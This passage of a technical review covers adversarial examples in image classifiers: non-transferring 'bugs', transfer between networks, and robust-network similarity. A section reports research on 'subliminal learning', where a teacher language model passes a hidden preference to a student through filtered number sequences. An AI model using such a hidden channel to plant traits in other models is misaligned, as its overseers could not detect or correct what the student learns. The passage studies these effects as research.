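L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term falls as f becomes more confident of the wrong class, and the second falls as the other ten networks become more confident of the right one. A standard targeted attack minimises only the first term. An attack meant to make f classify a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Other networks would probably respond to the blue as well, which would raise the second term, so including that term steers the search away from such changes.

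Nakkiran then tried the altered images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search, and counted how often it gave the chosen wrong class:

| Budget | Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per colour value | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per colour value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total length 2.5 | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% |
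| Total length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The search succeeded on nearly every image, so a perturbation within a standard size limit can cause this kind of error on almost any picture.

The change may still contain a useful pattern even if it doesn't transfer. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the seed determines which of several useful features a run learns, so f might rely on a real feature that the other networks didn't learn. Repeating the relabelling experiment with these images can test this possibility.

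Nakkiran used the version with fixed labels. When the training images came from standard attacks at 8/255, the new network classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When they came from non-transferring attacks, it classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible shapes and apparently nothing from the adversarial changes.

With fixed labels, visible shapes compete with the faint patterns, so random labels make a cleaner test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports results for both. With standard attacks, networks trained on the relabelled images reached 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones, which broadly confirms the original experiment. With non-transferring attacks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Guessing gives 10%, so the 11.3% for random labels makes it unlikely that these attacks added a useful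 pattern, even one that only f had learned.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They think Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the examples that stopped transferring were also useless as training data. When they added the result to their earlier comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. They also point out that fixing such bugs would not remove the features that standard attacks exploit. Both sides agree on what the experiment found and disagree mainly about which kind of example to emphasize.

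### How much do sibling networks react?

Nakkiran's search shows that errors peculiar to one network exist, but not how often an ordinary attack finds them. To measure this, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a score based on four siblings of the attacked network, trained in the same way from different seeds. Let F(x) be the average of the siblings' output probabilities for the image x. The score of an altered image x′ is

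JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / average of JS( F(a), F(b) )

where a is an ordinary image of the original class and b an ordinary image of the class that the attacked network now chooses. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score near 0 means that the siblings barely react to the change. A score of 1 means that the original and the altered image look as different to them as, say, a typical cat and a typical dog.

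The researchers ran a standard targeted attack with 100 steps on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and scored the examples that succeeded:

| Budget ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

About half of the successful examples were peculiar to the attacked network at the smallest budget, but hardly any were at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The share also fell for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.7% at 16/255.

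The percentages are shares of different sets of images, because a weaker attack succeeds less often. The network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly. The attack at 1/255 fooled it on roughly 28% of the test set, and about half of those examples were bugs. At 3/255 the attack fooled it on about 90%, and a third of those were bugs. The number of images with a bug therefore roughly doubled from 1/255 to 3/255, even though bugs made up a smaller share of the successful attacks.

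The bugs still exist at 8/255. Every change allowed by a budget of 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran found non-transferring examples for 98.6% of images at the larger budget. A standard attack misses them. The researchers suggest that predictive features shape the loss throughout training, so its gradient tends to point along those features once the budget is large enough to alter them. The same network is vulnerable through both bugs and predictive features, and the attack method and budget determine which an experiment finds.

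The threshold of 0.05 is strict. If the siblings are certain of the original class and the average distance in the denominator is as large as it can be, a score of 0.05 means that only half a percentage point of probability has shifted to another class. An example can score well above this and still fail to fool any sibling. This helps explain why almost no examples have low scores at 8/255, even though Nakkiran's transfer rate at the same budget is 52.1%. Many examples probably combine a pattern that every network responds to with something specific to the attacked one, and the researchers expect the two kinds to lie on a continuous spectrum.

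A low score could also come from a useful feature that the siblings failed to learn, rather than from a blind spot. If each run had a 50% chance of learning a feature, all four siblings would miss it only one time in sixteen, so such features are unlikely to explain half of the examples at 1/255. Features that few runs learn could explain more of them.

Superposition raises a similar difficulty, because attacks may fail to transfer between networks that use the same features but pack them differently. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the attacks closely followed each network's own arrangement. PGD's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best changes predicted from that arrangement, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0. Such an example would count as a bug under the sibling score, even though every input it alters carries real evidence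 about the class.

A different test distorts the examples instead of showing them to siblings. During training, the network saw randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured versions of each picture, which encouraged it to use features that survive these distortions. The researchers applied the same distortions to adversarial examples made at 16/255. The false label survived in 95.1% of the standard examples but only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, and 85.7% of the non-transferring ones returned to the correct class. This suggests that the non-transferring examples depend on a precise arrangement of pixels. However, the contrast may overstate how fragile bugs are in general, because Nakkiran's search also adds evidence for the correct class, which could help a distorted image return to it.

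### Removing bugs and removing features

If bugs depend on such precise arrangements, smoothing the network might remove them. The researchers plotted the loss around a few altered images and found that it formed a much sharper dip around a bug than around an example that used features. They then tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It minimises

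max over v of L(θ + v), for changes v to the weights of length at most ρ

so it favours flat regions over narrow valleys.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, had already found that SAM makes networks harder to attack. In one comparison, accuracy under a weak attack rose from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. They argue that SAM leads networks to rely more on robust features, and prove this for a linear classifier with one robust input and many non-robust ones.

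*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* disputes this explanation. With SAM, the share of successful attacks at 1/255 that scored below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. To test the features separately, the researchers guided an attack with the siblings' gradients, which don't reflect quirks that only the original network has. They then measured the smallest change that fooled the original network. It averaged 0.013 per colour value, or about 3/255, with or without SAM, so SAM had removed many bugs but left the features as fragile as before. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the average was 0.051, about four times as large.

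The two findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. In the linear model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, SAM multiplies the relative weight on the robust input by about 1 + ⅔ρ². For ρ = 0.1, the increase is less than 1%, far too small to show up in the measurements. The theorem may well give the right direction for the effect without explaining the gain in robustness, for which the removal of bugs is a better candidate explanation.

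Bugs do not explain every gap in robustness, though. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that was meant to keep only the features of a robust network. In the replication, a network trained normally on such a set classified 2.0% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. If the first network's remaining weaknesses were mostly bugs, its successful attacks should have had low scores, but only 6.4% scored below 0.05. The network had apparently learned non-robust features even though its training images came from a robust network.

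### Quirks from noisy labels

Nakkiran devised a toy problem to show how a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (near +1). Every pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks the average brightness would withstand any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel.

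But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that training finds the correct boundary early and then distorts it to fit the wrong labels. A white square labelled "black" differs from other white squares only in its pixel noise, so the network has to change its answer over a very short distance to fit it. Engstrom and colleagues note that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this problem without label noise or overfitting.

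The squares show that an adversarial example need not use a predictive pattern. But two networks trained on the same wrong labels might develop errors in the same places, so the squares don't show that each training run would produce different errors. Nakkiran did not test whether these examples transfer.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a general version. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover all possible inputs, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

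(8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits every label has a wrong answer within a distance ρ of at least a quarter of inputs. The reason is that, with enough data, nearly every well-populated ball contains a mislabelled example, and every other input in the ball is close to it.

The theorem holds for any training method, but it needs far more data than the experiments do. For handwritten digits and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, it requires at least 10^500 examples, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions, because for some data a classifier can fit all the noisy labels and still resist nearly every small change. They conclude that the biases of real networks and training methods must make the damage worse. Their experiments also suggest that human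 labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones, so the squares probably exaggerate what happens with photographs.

### Quirks where the data leave the boundary free

Adversarial examples can arise without wrong labels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites evidence that gradient descent can be too "dumb" to find an obvious rule, in contrast to the view that adversarial examples arise because it is "too smart" and finds patterns that people miss. The evidence comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), in which the task is to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on in 500 dimensions.

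One of their networks squares its hidden units, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. After a suitable rotation of the input, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The network classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet most of its 500 axes had an α outside this range. The paper's text puts the number at 325, and a caption puts it at 394.

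A network can be this accurate with a badly distorted boundary because a typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, and the errors average out. Suppose half of the αs are 0.5 and the other half 1.1, so all of them are wrong. Their average is 0.8, so for a random point on the inner sphere the sum is about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and it practically never reaches 1. On the outer sphere the sum is about 1.35, well above 1. But an attacker can move a point along the inner sphere towards the axes with α = 1.1. The sum passes 1 after the point moves about 0.36, whereas two random points on that sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

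Gradient descent can solve this problem. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the network fresh points at every step, about 50 million in all, every α ended up in the right range. But as with the squares, training did not stay at a robust solution. When they started a network from a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training kept lowering the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points, and this pushed some of the αs out of range.

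Gilmer and colleagues also prove that on this task any classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points. For a classifier with 99% accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.1. Networks of very different sizes came close to the theoretical limit, so they were about equally vulnerable for a given error rate. They may still have had different errors, because the theorem limits only how far away the nearest error can be, and networks that distorted different axes could all satisfy it. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

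The starting weights are a more direct source of differences between networks, because training doesn't change their components in directions that the training inputs never use. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that an attacker can exploit these unchanged components. In their setting, the data lie in a linear subspace, only the first layer is trained, and there are many more unused directions than hidden units. A small change at right angles to all the data can then reverse the network's answer. The same direction works for every input, though the necessary size varies. This direction is a combination of the unchanged components, so a run with another seed would have an unrelated direction, probably almost at right angles to the first.

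Photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly on it. For CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variation. Weight decay multiplies the leftover components of the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the common values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 37% of their original size would remain after 20,000 steps, so ordinary training might not remove them completely.

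Smaller starting weights help too. Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights moved the decision boundary further from the data in the unused directions, but had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the data's 32 dimensions.

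## Why do some effects pass only between networks with a common origin?

Every network trained on CIFAR-10 receives the same 3,072 colour values in the same order, so an attacker can make the same change to the input of each. Hidden layers have no common order, because the random seed affects what each unit responds to. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that this difference explains why a change to the input can carry over to a separately trained network, while a change made directly to hidden-layer activations usually can't.

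### Same function, different coordinates

Suppose a network turns the input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H activations, and computes its output with a list of weights w, called the readout:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks compute the same function, so any change to x harms both equally. If we instead add the same change δ to each network's representation, the first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by (Qᵀw) · δ. These shifts are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that Q happens to leave the readout unchanged.

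For example, suppose the first network has activations (3, 1) and readout (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with activations (1, 3) and readout (0, 1), and its output is also 3. Adding (−2, 0) to each network's activations lowers the first output to 1 but leaves the second at 3, because the second readout gives the changed unit a weight of 0.

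In a large layer, almost nothing carries over by luck. The most harmful δ of a given length points along w (or directly against it), and the share of the harm that reaches the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this share averages zero, since the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

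√(2 / (πH))

or 3.5% for H = 512. A bound that Gupta and colleagues give puts the chance of a share above 20%, in either direction, at less than one in ten thousand. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. In a ReLU layer the exact symmetry is a reordering of the units, but if the readout weights average zero, a random reordering gives nearly the same result. CKA ignores rotations and reorderings, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that changes to the activations will carry over.

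To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. Pixel changes worked about as well on the other networks as on the networks they were optimised on, or slightly less well. Changes at the inner layers worked on the networks they were optimised on but mostly failed on the others, even when optimised on seven networks at once. Making the changes larger didn't help.

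Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred a little. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the representations have not yet diverged much there, which fits the finding in *Convergent Learning* that early layers have more matching units. But even matching units would be in a different order in each network. The changes may also transfer because convolutional layers keep the layout of the image, so a change at the top left of the layer affects the top left of the picture in every network.

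The comparison may somewhat favor the pixel changes, because the limits on their size ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is eight times the usual 8/255, which is enough to draw visible parts of the chosen class.

Gupta and colleagues report the same contrast for language models and for models that combine language with images, except when the models had a common ancestor. They fine-tuned one Llama language model, continuing its training separately on three new datasets. Four snapshots from each run and the original made 13 models, and changes to the representation carried over consistently between them. For the same input, the activations of any two of these models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

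None of the 13 models moved far from the representation they all started with, so someone who compared two of them without knowing their history might wrongly conclude that training had led both to the same representation. CKA would not reliably reveal the mistake, since it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Similarly, the 100 BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights, which may explain much of their agreement on ordinary sentences.

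### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A common origin also matters for what one network can learn from another's outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of learning, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then tended to name owls when asked for its favourite animal.

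The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher instructed to love cats and a model of 7 billion weights. The model named cats 3.1% of the time before training on the teacher's numbers and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, named them 2.9% of the time.

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, the trait passed only when teacher and student began from the same or closely matched weights. They supported this with a theorem about a single small step of training. Teacher and student both start at the weights θ₀, and the teacher takes a step Δ that lowers its loss on some task. The student then receives any input at all and takes a step towards the teacher's output for it. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. Because both networks started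 at θ₀, their outputs now differ by about JΔ, and a gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJΔ

The dot product of the student's step with the teacher's step, Δ, is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. Whatever the input, the student's step therefore has a component in the teacher's direction or, in rare cases, is at right angles to it. Since Δ pointed down the gradient of the teacher's loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs also includes the difference between the two starting networks, which is unrelated to the task and can easily be much larger than JΔ.

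Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this version with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained the teacher on labelled digits through the ten digit outputs alone. Its auxiliary outputs changed as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the weights the teacher had before training and learned only to reproduce the three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, yet it classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

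The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two directions stay aligned after the first step, so Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment throughout training. The gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs and the gradient for classifying digits were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps, which was enough for the student to learn to classify digits. When the researchers removed the shared component from those steps, the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

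### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues ran a similar digit experiment in which a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. This looks like strong evidence that teacher and student need the same starting weights, but it doesn't show which of those weights have to match.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, replaced the student's weights one part at a time. The student still learned to classify digits when both hidden layers had new random weights, provided it was trained to match enough auxiliary outputs. It did no better than guessing when the digit outputs had new weights, and new weights for the auxiliary outputs also severely reduced its accuracy. A convolutional student could even learn from a fully connected teacher if the two shared their output weights.

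A network with one hidden value, ax, shows why. Its auxiliary output is 2ax and its class output is 3ax. Training moves the teacher's a from 1 to 1.5. A student with the same output weights that learns to match the teacher's auxiliary output also ends at a = 1.5, whatever value it started from, so its class output is correct. If the student's auxiliary weight were instead fixed at −2, matching the teacher would give a = −1.5, and its class output would have the wrong sign.

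The output weights therefore serve as common coordinates. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, a student that reproduces the teacher's outputs through the teacher's output weights can't settle on just any Q. Brockers and colleagues' students started from unrelated hidden weights and still converged, in a sense, on representations like the teacher's, but only because they shared its output weights. Li and colleagues' second student presumably differed from its teacher in both hidden and output weights, so its failure is compatible with this explanation.

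Common coordinates may matter in language models too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its activations that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Such a direction would be of little use in a network with different coordinates. The proposal doesn't cover the digit classifier, though. In the same paper, a digit student that could adjust only the constants added to its units stayed near 10% accuracy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a bias affects the teacher's numbers through internal structures that similar training data don't reliably produce. A student could then link the numbers to the bias only if it started out very similar to the teacher.

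### Language models with different histories

Later experiments show that subliminal learning in language models does not strictly require a common origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models, which had 160 million weights and differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained teachers to prefer an animal and students on the teachers' numbers, under many different settings. Then they counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparable control student did:

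| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than 5% of the students above every control, so some transfer occurred even in the last row. But it was much weaker, and the medians exclude students that showed no clear effect. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that had damaged the students' general language ability.

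The evidence that starting weights matter is weaker in a second model family, OLMo. Teachers and students from the same pretrained model again did best, with a median gain of 9.6 points. Pairs that shared only the random weights from which pretraining began gained 2.1 points, and pairs that shared only their training text gained 3.4.

Part of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number, which is simpler than the theorem suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced all the numbers in the training sequences with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer within the same model survived, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. If similar training text gives two models similar associations with particular numbers, a student might pick up a weak preference without sharing the teacher's internal coordinates.

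In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave students more of the teacher's output by training them to match its probabilities for every possible next token. Pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities include those for animal names, which are the same tokens in both models, just as pixels are the same inputs for every image classifier. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens and left out animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger one, though some of the effect remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

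Other tests across model families found little or no transfer through ordinary training text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student whose base model differed from its teacher's reached 9.5% accuracy at counting letters, while its control reached 9.3%. The student was capable of learning the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found only weak transfer between different base models.

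A failure to transfer can also come from the training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a correction of limited rank for each weight matrix. They found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they chose the best step size for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, students named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all their weights were trained. But full training also transferred the teacher's preference once the students had far more data. They suggest that restricting the student favours simpler solutions, which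 express that preference more strongly.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes to the prompts usually suppress the effect. So a single negative result between two models is weak evidence that nothing can pass between them. The comparison within the same study is more reliable, because it shows that the effect passes far better between models with a common origin than between models without one, under the same range of settings.

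### Shared pretraining and adversarial examples

A common origin can also raise the transfer rate of ordinary adversarial examples, because many image classifiers start from pretrained weights. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* with 60 networks that distinguish real pictures of faces from fake ones. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. The researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures, with ε = 8/255, so that one detector would accept them as real, then tested them on the other 59.

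They used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. The other attack, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after slight random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other relevant respects. The table gives the increase in the transfer rate, in percentage points, when the source and receiving networks shared a property:

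| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family, but not backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average transfer rate, which was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The difference between the attacks makes sense if both adversarial bugs and non-robust features exist. Slight distortions destroyed nearly all the non-transferring examples in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, so an attack that has to survive distortions should rely more on predictive features. The features a network uses depend on the images it learned from, both in pretraining and afterwards. This is only an interpretation, because Mamede and colleagues did not examine the detectors' gradients or representations.

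Inherited weights can explain only part of the table. Detectors with the same backbone and pretraining presumably started from identical pretrained weights, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may be inheritance. But the effect of pretraining comes mostly from pairs that can't have inherited the same weights, because the two detectors had different backbones in 750 of the 870 matched comparisons. Those pairs shared the pretraining images and task.

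Networks can also share many weaknesses even when average transfer rates are low. Mamede and colleagues calculated what share of pictures would fool a detector if the attacker could choose the best source network and attack for each picture. They excluded sources with the same backbone and sources whose training set contained all of the receiving detector's fake pictures. On average, 64.5% of pictures would still fool the detector, though a real attacker would need feedback from it to make those choices.

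Each of the 60 configurations had only one training run, so the study can't show how much of the transfer depends on the seed. Pretraining the same backbone twice from different random weights, then fine-tuning both networks on the same faces, would separate the effect of inherited weights from that of shared architecture and data.

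## Do networks trained to resist attack become more alike?

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify the worst altered version of each image instead of the image itself. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change within the budget and E is the average over the training images. Each training step has two parts. PGD first alters the images in the batch to raise the loss, and an ordinary gradient step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

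The attack reverses the non-robust features, so a network that relies on them has a high loss and has to learn others. This leaves fewer features to learn, so two runs are more likely to learn the same ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) treats robustness as a constraint on which features a network should learn. In robust networks, images with similar representations also had similar content, which is often not true of standard networks.

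Even if adversarial training leaves fewer features for a network to learn, two networks could still learn different ones. A car's wheels and headlights are both too large for a small change to the image to erase, so the random seed could still determine which of them a robust network learns, as Allen-Zhu and Li argue for standard networks. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and networks that make more errors can disagree on more images.

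Most of these experiments train networks against changes whose total length is at most ε, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels, a length of 3 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2 out of 255 per colour value, and a length of 0.1 corresponds to a change of less than 0.1 out of 255.

### Slightly robust source networks

Even training against changes of length 0.1 makes a network a much better source of transferable attacks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, took ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training and made targeted adversarial examples on each, starting from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The table gives the share of altered pictures that various standard networks put in the chosen class:

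| Receiving network | Standard source | Source trained at ε = 0.1 | Source trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The CLIP result is the most surprising, because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and was never trained on ImageNet's labels. Transfer fell again when the source network was very robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that such a network doesn't use many of the faint patterns that standard networks use, so an attack on it doesn't change them.

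Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon also tested whether the attacks transferred whole representations or only the final class. They altered one picture until the source network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second picture, then measured how similar a receiving network's representations of the two pictures were. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with a standard source, 0.53 with a source trained at ε = 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at ε = 5. For ViT, the corresponding values were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09. In a shorter paper, *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), they propose that slightly robust networks have universal features, which tend to overlap with those of every other network trained on the same data.

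All the source networks were ResNet-50s, so the experiments don't show whether two slightly robust networks of different designs resemble each other. Part of the gain may also come from removing adversarial bugs, which would force an attack to use patterns that other networks share. The standard ResNet-50 might have the same patterns, but an attack on it can succeed without using them.

### Inverted images

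*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) makes the stronger claim that robust networks tend towards one set of representations whatever their architecture. The paper starts from a flaw in the usual comparisons. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same pictures and score as similar under CKA, although they use different features.

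*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains how inverted images separate such features. The method, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust training set, alters a starting image until a network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to a target image. If the starting image shows a toucan and the target shows a cat, the result for the network that uses tails is a toucan with a cat's tail. The search doesn't add ears because they would not bring the representation any closer to the target. The network that uses ears therefore does not detect a cat in the altered image.

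Across nine standard architectures, the average CKA score was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet images and much lower on inverted images. Similarity on inverted images rose as the networks became more robust. Width can't explain this rise, because adversarial training doesn't change the number of units in a layer.

Inverted images probably exaggerate how different standard networks are. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) gives examples in which the inverted images of standard networks look almost exactly like the starting image, while those of robust networks visibly contain parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish. An inverted image from a standard network is therefore much like a targeted adversarial example. Two standard networks might both use a cat's tail, but if a faint pattern changes the representation more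 easily than a tail, the search will add the pattern instead. A low score would then show that the networks differ in their faint patterns, but would be little evidence about the visible features they share.

### Similar representations and different predictions

If robust networks were interchangeable, they would make the same predictions. Klabunde and colleagues tested this with seven convolutional networks on ImageNet, each trained at up to five levels of robustness from ε = 0 to ε = 3. They compared only networks trained at the same level. As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed more on inverted images but less on ordinary ones.

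Lower accuracy accounts for some of this fall. ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ordinary images correctly without adversarial training and 62.8% with it at ε = 3. Two networks with unrelated errors would both be right on about 57% of the images at the first accuracy and 39% at the second. Klabunde and colleagues reply that the robust networks still agreed much less than their accuracies allow. They also report that agreement rose relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, but they give this little weight because the lowest value would require a very unlikely pattern of errors.

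The experiment therefore shows that these robust networks don't compute nearly the same function, but adversarial training may still make their errors more alike. To find out, we would need a measure that corrects for accuracy, like the one Goel and colleagues used for language models.

Klabunde and colleagues also checked whether the similarity of representations was an artefact of CKA by adding Procrustes distance, a measure of shared neighbours, and a measure that compares the overall shape of the two sets of points. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, for both ordinary and inverted images. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. For these networks, similarity still rose with robustness on inverted images, but on ordinary images only the neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness.

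ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10 provide weaker tests than ImageNet. The ImageNet100 comparison included only four architectures, which had fairly similar representations at every level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, several networks performed poorly even without adversarial training. One reached only 81.5% accuracy, compared with about 94% for the ResNet that Jordan trained. Networks that have learned a task badly may differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. Still, a claim about robust networks in general should hold on more than one dataset, and so far the evidence for ordinary images is consistent only on ImageNet.

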